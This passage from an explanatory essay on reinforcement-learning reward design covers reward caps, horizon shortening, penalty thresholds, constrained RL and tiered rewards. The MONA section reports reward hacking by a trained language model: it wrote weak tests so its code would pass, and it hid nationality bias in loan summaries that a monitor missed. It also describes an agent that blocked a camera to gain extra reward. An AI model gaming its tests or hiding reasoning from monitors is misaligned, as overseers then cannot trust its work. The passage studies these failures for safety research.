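Chitra's algorithm has the same difficulty. It multiplies the step rewards by a scale factor and limits that factor using the best return the agent could get. That return comes from the scaled rewards, so it rises with the factor it is supposed to limit. A designer would need a separate estimate of what the task is worth to use the algorithm.

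### Capping the reward

Designers can also cap an agent's reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggest caps as a defence against strategies with a small chance of an enormous reward. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of one million is worth 1,000 on average, but only 0.1 under a cap of 100. They add that designers may need to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step.

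For loops, it makes a large difference whether the cap applies to each step or to the total. A cap of 100 per step changes neither reward in the example, so at γ = 0.99 the agent still loops. A cap of 100 on the total from all sources ends the loop's rewards after 100 steps, which lowers the value of looping from 100 to 63.4, less than the 81.8 for going to the goal. Looping for a while first is no better, because each reward from the loop reduces how much of the goal's reward fits under the cap.

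A cap on total reward barely reduces the loop's value to an agent with a short horizon. At γ = 0.8, the first 20 rewards supply nearly all of that value, and their total is well below the cap. The agent must also be able to observe how much reward it has collected, or it cannot tell when the loop has stopped giving any.

A per-step cap on reward makes side-effect rewards more likely to outweigh the task if it is low enough to reduce the task reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven video games and set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. It noted that the agents could not tell large rewards from small ones. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) makes the same criticism of later work that clipped rewards to between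 −1 and 1, because an agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1,000 from a reward of 1.

If the agent can collect a side reward r = 1 at every step, that reward outweighs a task reward R = 1 given only once, because the task would need (1 − γ)·γ^T to exceed 1, which is impossible. A useful per-step cap must apply only to the side reward and be below (1 − γ)·γ^T·R.

Caps can even create loops that give the agent a net reward each time it repeats them. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language-model agents that earn credit for completing parts of a task and lose it for undoing them. Without a cap, gains and losses cancel around any loop. With a cap of 0.3 per step, a large loss counts as only 0.3, while the agent earns the credit back in several smaller steps. The agent can therefore gain 0.3 by breaking, repairing and rechecking one item,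 even though this returns the task to its starting state. At γ = 0.99, repeating this every three steps without a time limit would give a total discounted reward of about 10.

In practice the loop did little harm. It occurred in 1.2 to 1.5 percent of 57,600 training attempts, the cap removed more credit than it added on average, and the researchers did not see agents repeat the loop to gain reward.

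No cap on reward helps when the side reward is the same size as the reward for doing the task properly. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess. It can close its eyes and get the same reward as it would in a clean room, so any cap that allows the reward for cleaning also allows the reward for closing its eyes.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

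A shorter horizon gives less weight to endless loops, but also to distant goals and later penalties. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed shortening the horizon as far as possible and supplying the missing foresight separately. Training credits each action only with the reward for that step, as if γ were 0. That reward is the ordinary immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for the future.

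For the corridor robot, this replaces the loop inequality with a simpler one. The robot will head for the office if the approval for a step forward exceeds the approval for a step of polishing by more than r. The distance and the discount factor no longer matter, and the polishing rewards cannot accumulate.

The protection depends on what the overseer counts as useful. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval score equals the future return under an optimal policy, MONA produces an optimal policy for the original rewards. In the corridor with γ = 0.99 and r = 1, that policy is to polish forever, so the overseer has to leave future polishing rewards out of the score.

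Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA against exploits in which one action sets up a reward that arrives later. One of their test environments is a small grid where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers intended the agent to push in one box, but it can block the camera's view and push in two. The second box adds 1 to the reward, and it would take 100 extra steps to cancel that. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so without discounting, the exploit earns more than pushing in one box.

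Agents with long horizons blocked the camera, while agents with a horizon of one step and accurate approval scores did not. With noise added to the scores, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the released data for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, these agents used the exploit 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

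Two further experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward if the code passed those tests. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but too simple, and its code did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on the held-out tests.

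In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and a monitor failed to detect this. With MONA, changing the stated nationality made no difference to the decisions.

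The contrast is clear in all three cases, though the researchers built the environments so that the exploit took more than one step. Another environment, where two agents bid in auctions, showed no such contrast because ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that a poorly chosen approval score can undo the benefit. In the loan experiment, they had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the score. The model learned to steer the copy through the wording of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks sensible without seeing its outcome.

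Because of this restriction, an agent trained with MONA will not learn a plan whose merit the overseer cannot see, even if the plan is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. MONA also does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that simply returned the expected answers. In 2025 the team thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

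A designer who wants to keep some planning can let the agent count rewards over the next M steps and ignore everything later, but the agent may still loop. If it does not discount rewards inside the window, the goal's reward counts in full however late in the window it arrives. With M = 50 and a goal 20 steps away, the agent would do best to loop for 29 steps before setting off, and at the next step the same plan would be best again. A longer window also does not always improve performance. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the most possible, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

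Accurate approval scores are expensive to collect from people, so Heath replaced them with predictions from simple trained classifiers. The best agent trained this way never used the camera exploit, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task may also be too poorly trained to find the exploit, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

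## How large must a penalty for harm be?

A designer can penalize the harm that comes with a side reward instead of limiting the reward itself. The penalty must outweigh everything the agent could gain by causing the harm.

Suppose that a ramp leads from the mail robot's corridor down to a stairwell. Once on the ramp, the robot cannot stop, and a faulty sensor gives it a reward of 1 for each of the 22 steps it rolls. It crashes on the last step, where the designer subtracts a penalty p. Staying in the corridor is worth 0 at worst. The robot is sure to keep off the ramp if

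(1 + γ + … + γ²¹) − γ²¹·p < 0

With γ = 0.99, the rewards on the ramp are worth 19.8 and each unit of penalty counts as 0.81, so p must exceed 24.5. With γ = 0.8, the rewards are worth only 5.0, but each unit of penalty counts as 0.0092, so p must exceed 538. The short-sighted robot needs a penalty about 22 times as large because the harm comes after the rewards.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

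*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that a threshold like this exists for a broad class of problems. The proof starts from the viability kernel, the set of states where the agent can still avoid failure forever. From any state outside the kernel, the agent will eventually fail whatever it does. The top of the ramp is such a state, because the robot is still undamaged there but has already made the mistake that makes failure certain.

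They also assume that failure takes at most T_f steps from a doomed state. On the ramp, T_f is 20, the number of steps from the top to the crash.

The proof compares the best that can happen outside the kernel with the worst that can happen inside it. In a doomed state, the agent can at most collect the largest available reward R until it fails, and then it pays the penalty. Its value is therefore no more than

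R·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − γ^(T_f)·p

This falls without limit as p grows. A safe state is worth at least V_min, the lowest value that any state in the kernel has under the best policy that never fails. V_min does not depend on p, because such a policy never pays the penalty. At some finite p, every action that leaves the kernel is therefore worth less than every action that stays in it. Solving for that p gives

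p* = [R·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + g/γ − V_min] / γ^(T_f)

Here the reward gap g is the largest immediate reward for leaving the kernel minus the smallest for staying in it. The ramp has R = 1, g = 1 and V_min = 0, which gives the 24.5 and 538 calculated above.

With any penalty above p*, an optimal agent that starts in the kernel never fails and does the task as well as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because it never incurs the penalty.

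The condition guarantees safety but isn't necessary for it, so a smaller penalty may also work. The condition in the Snake study, by contrast, guarantees trouble when it is met.

### What raises the threshold

A long horizon seems to help in the ramp example, but that depends on whether the agent can receive negative rewards while staying safe. The last column of this table allows rewards down to −1 and assumes that the worst safe state gives the agent a reward of −1 at every step forever. V_min is then −1/(1 − γ), and the gap g is 2. T_f is 20 throughout.

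| γ | p* with rewards from 0 to 1 | p* with rewards from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 538 | 1,080 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 174 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 24.5 | 148 |
| 0.999 | 22.2 | 1,043 |

If an agent keeps losing reward while it stays safe, a far-sighted agent may crash to end the losses. Massiani and colleagues show this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. If crossing the shelf takes five units of time and the fall takes one, the penalty for crashing must exceed 4.4 to deter an agent with a horizon of one unit. The threshold is higher if the horizon is much shorter or much longer.

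The penalty can be smaller when failure comes sooner. If the designer applied the penalty and ended the episode early enough to cut T_f from 20 to 5, the threshold on the ramp would drop from 24.5 to 7.2 at γ = 0.99, and from 538 to 15 at γ = 0.8. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest of several linked failures. If a sensor can detect when the robot enters the ramp, the designer should penalise that instead of the crash.

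The required penalty also depends on where the task reward is placed. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When they rewarded only the exact resting point, any positive penalty was enough, because the satellite could not earn that reward once failure was unavoidable. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could earn reward while passing through too fast to recover. A third reward function subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, which made some safe states unattractive, and the required penalty was 136.

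These penalties are large compared with rewards of about 1. A designer who can give the task reward only in states where the agent can safely remain may need little or no penalty.

Designers can also charge for failure continuously. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step from then on. If failure follows an unsafe action within H steps, that action is worth at most

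[r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H]/(1 − γ)

and staying safe is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest task rewards. Safe actions therefore win if C exceeds (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max. With rewards from 0 to 1, H = 20 and γ = 0.99, a charge of just over 0.22 per step is enough. It looks tiny, but an endless charge of that size is worth about 22, close to the single penalty of 24.5. At γ = 0.8 the charge has to be about 86 per step.

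### Why designers can seldom compute it

To use the formula for p*, a designer must know which states are doomed, how long failure can take and how bad safe behaviour can get. The last requires the best safe policy, which the designer hoped to obtain by training with the penalty. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are often hard to obtain, and offer the formula mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers the threshold.

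Cautious estimates can replace the exact values, but they may make the penalty much larger. If the designer of the ramp assumed a T_f of 40 instead of 20, the penalty at γ = 0.99 would rise from 24.5 to 52. At γ = 0.8 it would rise from 538 to about 47,000.

The proof also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the agent's value for one state can change without affecting its value for another. A neural network breaks the second assumption, since lowering its estimate for a doomed state can also lower its estimates for similar safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case. A penalty also deters only the harms the designer has listed.

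### When failure is a matter of chance

Suppose the robot can reach the office by a 5-step route past the stairwell, with a 10 percent chance of falling at the end, or by a 15-step route with no risk. Each step has a reward of −1, falling has a penalty of p, and there is no discounting. The expected return is −5 − 0.1p for the short route and −15 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route only if p exceeds 100. If the chance of falling were 1 percent, p would have to exceed 1,000. The penalty needed to make the robot avoid an accident increases as the accident becomes less likely.

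Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, studied the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies as safe as possible whatever the task rewards are. They call it the Minmax penalty and bound it using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the expected length of the longest route to an ending, counting only policies that do eventually reach one. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. In the proof, it serves as the smallest non-zero difference between two policies in the chance of ending safely. If task rewards lie between R_MIN and R_MAX, the agent is as safe as possible when the reward for an unsafe ending is below

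min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D/C}

The product (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D is the most that the agent could gain along the way by choosing a riskier policy. Dividing by C accounts for how little extra risk the agent might take for that gain. Massiani and colleagues divide by γ^(T_f) for a similar reason, since it is the smallest weight that an inevitable failure can have.

In the two-route example, suppose step rewards can be anywhere from −1 to 0. D is 15 and C is 0.1, so the formula gives −150. The designer needs the extra 50 because the task rewards could have totaled 0 on the short route and −15 on the long one.

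An early version of this work treated the formula as an exact threshold. Under part (i) of its theorem, any reward for unsafe endings below the threshold makes the optimal policy safe. Under part (ii), any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. Part (ii) is false as worded. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a single state has a safe exit with a reward of 1 and an unsafe exit with a reward of −0.5. D and C are both 1, so the formula gives −1. The unsafe exit's reward is higher than that, yet the optimal agent takes the safe exit. It would do so even if the safe exit had a reward of 0, so −0.5 is low enough for every task reward in the range.

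In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues no longer claim to calculate the Minmax penalty exactly. They give lower and upper bounds for it and prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do so efficiently in every large environment. A penalty at least as large as the one given by the original formula still guarantees safety, but a smaller penalty is not necessarily unsafe.

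A chain walk, a small environment in which the optimal policy was computed for a range of penalties, illustrates the trade-off. Penalties that were too small left the optimal policy unsafe, and very large ones slowed the agent's learning.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing D and C by letting the agent set its own penalty. During training, the agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe steps. The method works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no setting for the designer to tune.

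This difference can be too small when accidents are rare. In the two-route example, all accurate state values lie between −15 and 0, so the penalty would be at most 15. The short route would then be worth −6.5, and the robot would keep taking it. The rule works better when some states make an accident very likely. The penalty lowers the values of those states, which widens the range of values and raises the penalty further.

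The approach made agents safer in experiments. In a grid world with lava, where the agent could randomly slip off course, it learned a short route or a longer, safer one depending on how often it slipped. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. Other methods that tried to keep collisions at zero still failed often. The agent with the learned penalty failed much less, but earned lower returns because it took long detours. When episodes continued after a collision, which the theory doesn't cover, this agent was still safer than the others but had trouble doing the task and staying safe at the same time.

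A single penalty treats every failure as equally bad, so a designer who considers some harms worse than others needs several tiers of reward.

### When a little harm is acceptable

Eliminating risk is often impossible or impractical, so a designer may prefer to allow a small amount. Massiani and colleagues use a two-action example to show that a fixed penalty is a poor way to allow limited risk. One action keeps the agent safe and earns nothing. The other earns 1 at the next step and leads to failure, with the penalty one step later. The discount factor γ is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of up to 0.01. The best permitted policy chooses the risky action 10 percent of the time.

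With a penalty p, the risky action is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.1p). If p is below 10, the optimal agent always takes the risk, and if p is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10 the two actions are tied, so every mixture is optimal, including one that always fails. No penalty reliably produces the 10 percent the designer wanted. (The figure assumes that the agent chooses only once. If it can choose again after each safe step, the right frequency is 1 in 11, but the tie is still at 10.)

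This also explains why an excessive penalty doesn't make an optimal agent perform worse in the zero-risk problem, where the agent already never fails and can't become any safer. Once the designer permits some risk, too large a penalty makes the agent give up reward it was allowed to earn.

Constrained reinforcement learning handles limits on harm by adjusting the penalty for it during training. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) give the agent a task reward and a safety score, each between 0 and 1 at every step. The discounted total of the safety scores must be at least b. The agent trains on the task reward plus λ times the safety score, where λ is called the multiplier.

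The multiplier needed depends on the slack ζ, which is how far the safest possible policy exceeds b. At the right multiplier λ*, the best policy for the combined objective

task value + λ*·(safety value − b)

scores exactly V*, the highest task value that the limit permits. The safest policy scores at least λ*·ζ on the same objective, because its task value can't be negative. So λ*·ζ is at most V*, and V* is at most 1/(1 − γ), which gives

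λ* ≤ 1/(ζ(1 − γ))

Suppose the robot gets a safety score of 1 for each step away from the stairwell and can stay away forever. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If the designer requires 95, the slack is 5 and the multiplier need not exceed 20. A requirement of 99.5 raises the bound to 200. If the designer requires all 100, the slack is zero and the formula gives no limit.

Massiani and colleagues could still prove that a finite penalty exists at zero slack because they assumed that outcomes are deterministic and that the time to failure is bounded. Under these assumptions, the agent can't gain reward by causing an arbitrarily small amount of harm.

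Liu and colleagues' algorithm lowers λ when the current policy is safer than required and raises it when the policy is not safe enough, up to a cap of twice the bound. After training, it randomly picks one of the policies from all rounds, which provides the mixture of cautious and risky behaviour that a fixed penalty could not. If the final policy must meet the limit exactly, their bound on the number of training samples grows with 1/ζ², so reducing the slack ζ from 5 to 0.5 would multiply that bound by about 100.

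If no policy can meet the limit, the algorithm will keep raising the multiplier until it reaches its cap, and the task reward will count for less and less. Recent methods generally assume this won't happen. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), for example, assumes that some policy stays within the limit by some margin. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to damage task performance when chance makes failure unavoidable, and recommend a limit on risk instead.

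Jiang, Mai and colleagues instead add the harm caused so far to the agent's state and penalise only the runs that exceed the limit. Because the agent can see how much more harm it can cause without exceeding the limit, it can take a risk early on and then stop. A fixed penalty for each harmful act is the same whether or not the agent has reached the limit.

### Limits on the worst moment

Limiting total or average harm allows an agent to offset one very bad act with many harmless ones. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in training small language models to reason like larger ones. Training rewarded the small model, the student, for correct final answers and penalized it for choosing words to which the larger model, the teacher, assigned a low probability. The student could take an invalid reasoning step and dilute the penalty with stock phrases.

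Zimmer and colleagues proved that no constant penalty weight reproduces a limit on the worst moment in every problem. They therefore required the average penalty so far to stay below a threshold at every point in the answer. At the first violation, the student received a reward of −n and could earn nothing more. The model needs no separate record of its remaining allowance, because the text it has already written determines that allowance.

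As n goes to infinity, the optimal policy satisfies the limit with certainty, but only if some policy still has a finite value. A policy with even a tiny chance of violating the limit would have a value of minus infinity. Language models normally give every possible next word some probability, so a trained student model can come close to certainty but not reach it. Zimmer and colleagues' student models met the limit almost always in training and about 80 percent of the time on new problems.

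The limit is also less strict than its name suggests. After k unpenalised words, the next word can carry a penalty of up to k + 1 times the threshold without violating the limit. Harmless text therefore still helps the student when it comes before a bad step, though no longer when it comes after.

### What an oversized penalty costs

A huge penalty can cause problems during training, when the agent is not optimal, fails often, and has to learn from a limited number of attempts. A designer might choose one because the threshold is hard to compute and larger penalties don't alter the optimal policy in the zero-risk case.

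One drawback of a large penalty is that it makes returns noisy. Suppose the agent fails in 1 percent of episodes. With a penalty of 25, the failures alone give the return a standard deviation of about 2.5, so averaging 6 or 7 episodes is enough to estimate the mean return to within about 1. With a penalty of 2,500, the same precision takes about 62,000 episodes. Making the penalty 100 times as large multiplies the data needed by 10,000. Until the agent has that much data, random variation in the number of failures will hide which actions help with the task.

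Exact penalty methods replace a limit with a penalty large enough to have the same optimal solution. Belouadah and colleagues argue that the large coefficients can amplify errors in the estimated gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. Zimmer and colleagues had the same problem, because a single badly chosen word could change the return for the whole answer to −n. They reduced the noise by having the teacher score every possible next word, so that training could calculate the average immediate penalty exactly instead of relying on the word the student sampled.

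A huge penalty can also teach the agent to do nothing. Suppose a delivery is worth 80, standing still is worth 0, and an untrained robot falls down the stairs on 5 percent of its trips. If a fall forfeits the delivery reward and incurs a penalty p, a trip is worth 76 − 0.05p on average, so with any penalty above 1,520 the robot does better by standing still. A trained robot that falls once in a thousand trips does better by delivering unless the penalty exceeds about 80,000. With a penalty of 5,000, the trained robot should therefore deliver, but an untrained robot may stop moving before it learns to deliver safely.

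In Zimmer and colleagues' experiments, heavier penalties made students cautious in a similar way. The table shows results for one student on a set of competition mathematics problems. Compliance is the share of answers whose worst moment stayed within a fixed limit.

| Penalty weight | Correct answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| 0.001 | 34.6% | 61.5% |
| 0.01 | 32.9% | 78.5% |
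| 0.1 | 28.9% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 85.1% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 84.4% |

A very small penalty weight more than doubled compliance with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 lowered accuracy by another 2.6 points and did not improve compliance. The best student trained with a hard limit got 34.9 percent of answers right with 81.3 percent compliance, which none of the fixed weights matched.

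Simulated robots show the same waste. Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine tasks, each with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. On a task with a four-legged walker, one penalty-based method had a cost of only 13.9 and a return of 2,755, while their own method, CSPO, had a cost of 24.5 and a return of 3,232. On a task with a one-legged hopper, another penalty-based method had a return of 186, about a ninth of CSPO's return on that task, and still exceeded the cost limit.

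Ordinary multipliers adjust late. They are still small when violations begin and still large after the agent has recovered, so the agent swings between taking too many risks and being too cautious. CSPO addresses this by adding a temporary correction to the multiplier whenever the agent breaks the limit and removing it once the agent is safe again. The correction is smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost. On a running task called HalfCheetah, however, another method earned a reward of 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

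*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) traces excessive caution partly to poor estimates of where the danger lies. An agent that is unsure which states are harmful is cautious in all of them. The paper's method accounts for uncertainty in the danger estimates and improves them where data is scarce. It reduced safety violations by about 40 percent, while rewards stayed the same or rose.

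An agent needs examples of violations to estimate accurately which states are safe, but a safer agent produces fewer of them. As violations become rare, its estimates get worse and its behaviour can become unsafe again. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. A larger penalty does not solve it, because the agent must recognise that an action leads to harm before a penalty can deter it.

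## Can priorities be built into the size of rewards?

The designer of a mail robot knows that falling down the stairs is worse than wasting time in the corridor, and that delivering the letter is best. The designer could rank the robot's states this way and make the rewards so unequal that no amount of time in a lower rank is worth giving up a higher one. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) worked out how unequal the rewards must be.

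They call the ranks tiers, and every state in a tier has the same reward. The simplest version has three tiers. Goals end the episode well, obstacles end it badly, and all other states form the background. The rule is

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the value of staying in the background forever. Reaching a goal must be worth more than that, and hitting an obstacle less.

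Unlike the bound for the polishing robot, this rule doesn't depend on the distance to the goal. The polishing robot earns no side reward while it rolls to the office, but an agent in a tiered environment earns the background reward at every step, whether it is wandering or heading for the goal. If the robot earned 1 for each step in the corridor regardless of what it did there, any delivery reward above 100 would be enough at γ = 0.99, however far away the office was.

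### What three tiers guarantee

Zhou and colleagues compare policies by the probability that the agent has reached a goal by step t and the probability that it has hit an obstacle by step t. One policy is strictly better than another if, at every t, its goal probability is at least as high and its obstacle probability at least as low, and at least one of these probabilities differs at some t. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is strictly better. Zhou and colleagues prove that a reward that follows the rule always makes a Pareto-optimal policy optimal.

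To see why, write b for r_background/(1 − γ). An agent that reaches a goal at step t has a return of (1 − γ^t)·b + γ^t·r_goal, and the same formula holds for obstacles. Averaging over all the ways an episode can go gives the value of a policy:

b + (r_goal − b)·G − (b − r_obstacle)·O

G is the discounted chance of reaching a goal, in which an arrival at step t counts γ^t, and O is the same for obstacles. Under the rule, both brackets are positive. A strictly better policy raises G, lowers O or does both, so it has a higher value, and the policy it beats can't be optimal. The transition probabilities affect G and O but not the signs of the brackets, so the designer doesn't need to know them. (The published proof leaves out episodes that never end. They are worth exactly b, and the formula above covers them.)

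Zhou and colleagues give three example rewards for a small grid world with lava, a goal and moves that sometimes slip. With γ = 0.9, b is ten times the background reward.

| Lava | Background | Goal | b | Does it follow the rule? | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | No, lava equals b | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | No, lava is above b | Not Pareto-optimal |

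All three rows sensibly give lava the lowest reward and the goal the highest, but in the last row the agent still has little reason to avoid lava. Wandering forever reduces its total reward by 9, while falling into the lava reduces it by only 1. The middle row is exactly on the boundary, where the bracket in front of O is zero, so lava counts against the agent only because falling in rules out reaching the goal. That was enough in this grid, which shows that the rule is sufficient but not necessary.

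Putting rewards in the intuitive order does not reliably produce good policies. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 random sets of rewards with lava below background and background below goal, and 90.5 percent of them led to policies that were not Pareto-optimal. This high rate is unsurprising. If a designer draws three rewards uniformly between −1 and 1 and sorts them, only about 8 percent of the draws follow the rule at γ = 0.9, because the rule multiplies the middle reward by ten.

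Pareto-optimality is a modest standard, though. The robot can take a 5-step route past the stairwell, on which it falls 10 percent of the time, or a safe 15-step route. The short route delivers sooner and the long one avoids the stairs, so neither is better on both counts. With γ = 0.9, a background reward of 0 and a goal reward of 1, the robot takes the short route unless the reward for falling is below about −5.5, but the rule only requires that reward to be below 0. A designer who wants the robot to put avoiding the stairs ahead of almost everything else still needs a penalty threshold.

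### The price of more tiers

With more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues require every reward to be zero or negative and each tier to satisfy

r_i < r_(i+1)/(1 − γ)

where a higher number means a better tier. One step in a tier then costs more than staying in the next tier up for ever. The agent should therefore climb towards the top tier and avoid slipping back.

The argument for this is less rigorous than the proof for three tiers. It treats the higher tiers as if reaching them ended the episode, but a state in a higher tier may lead straight to the worst one. A far-sighted agent will avoid such a state, so it won't always move up the tiers as fast as it can. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no policy can spend less time in the worst tier than the optimal policy does and at least as much in each of the others. That proof requires only that the worst tier have the lowest reward, so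 it doesn't justify the large gaps between rewards.

The required ratios between tiers multiply, so if there are k tiers and the goal's reward is 0, the harshest penalty must be at least (1/(1 − γ))^(k−2) times the mildest one.

| Tiers | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 9 | 128 | 10 million | 100 trillion |

With six tiers and γ = 0.99, the rewards span eight orders of magnitude. An agent that stores a separate value for each state can handle this range, but a neural network estimates all values with the same parameters. Designers usually rescale rewards to a small range first. If that range is −1 to 0, the six tiers become −1, −0.01, −0.0001, −0.000001, −0.00000001 and 0. A network whose estimates are off by 0.001 can recognise the two worst tiers but can't tell the other four apart.

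Training does little to correct this, because it typically minimises the squared error. Misjudging the worst tier by 1 percent adds 10⁻⁴ to the squared error, while confusing the goal with the tier below it adds 10⁻¹⁶. The network can therefore learn to avoid disasters but barely learn to pursue the task. Clipping the rewards instead of rescaling them would give several tiers the same reward.

### Do tiers speed up learning?

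In an environment called Flag Grid, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. There were six tiers, and each flag moved the agent up one. Zhou and colleagues compared the tiered reward with a plain reward of −1 per step and 1 at the goal, and with the same reward plus a bonus based on changes in tier. Q-learning agents learned fastest with the tiered reward.

When all value estimates started at zero, agents with the tier bonus were far slower than those with the plain reward. Discounting made the bonus positive for staying in the same tier, and in the lowest tiers it far exceeded the penalty of 1 per step. Actions the agents had already tried therefore looked better than untried ones, so the agents explored little. High initial estimates largely removed this problem, but agents with the tiered reward still did better than those with the bonus. Comparing the tiered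 reward with the bonus is fairer than comparing it with the plain reward, which carries no information about the tiers.

In four other small environments, adding tiers also shortened the time agents took to first reach the goal. In three navigation tasks where neural networks learned from images, agents did best overall with the tiered reward, although results in one task, FourRooms, varied widely between runs.

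In FourRooms, using more than five tiers made learning worse. Zhou and colleagues blame the rescaling, which they say left the better tiers with rewards between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ in size. But those figures are for γ = 0.99, and they had set γ to 0.5 in these experiments to avoid the problem. At 0.5, the smallest non-zero reward with nine tiers is about 0.004. The effective horizon is also only two steps, which may have hurt learning in a task with long routes.

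The experiments measured how soon agents reached the goal. They did not test whether agents kept to the ranking when a lower tier offered something tempting.

### Ranking goals without weights

A lexicographic objective ranks rewards the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent maximises its return from the most important reward and uses the next reward only to choose between policies that tie, so the designer doesn't have to choose weights.

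*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) presents learning algorithms for rewards ranked by priority. One algorithm keeps separate Q-values for each reward. In every state, it discards actions whose Q-value for the top reward is more than a tolerance τ below the best, then repeats this with the next reward. Without the tolerance, small estimation errors would break every tie, and the lower rewards would never affect the choice of action.

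Skalse and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of any two actions. They must mean the smallest non-zero difference, because no τ can meet the condition when two actions tie, and the lower-priority reward matters only in a tie. They call the condition "quite strong", since a designer generally can't know that difference in advance.

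For any other τ, they proved that the loss in the top reward's return is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the long run. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a tolerance of τ = 0.01 could lose up to 1 from that return, because small losses allowed at every step add up just as small side rewards do.

The algorithms were tested on tasks that ranked safety above performance. In a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time, one lexicographic agent was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. Strict ranking makes this outcome likely because, when any move could go wrong, almost every step towards the goal changes the risk a little. Ties in safety become rare, so the task reward, which only breaks ties, has almost no influence. Two other lexicographic agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the competing methods.

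In a simulated road junction, agents trained with each method collided about as often as if they had driven at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A designer who ranked avoiding collisions above reaching the destination might disagree.

### When finite weights are enough

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a designer who wants the robot to refuse every risk of disaster, however small. No finite penalty achieves this, because the penalty needed to deter an accident grows without limit as the accident becomes less likely. Ordinary utility theory assumes continuity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Their analysis builds on Hausner's 1954 theorem that without this assumption, preferences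 may require a ranked list of utilities instead of a single number.

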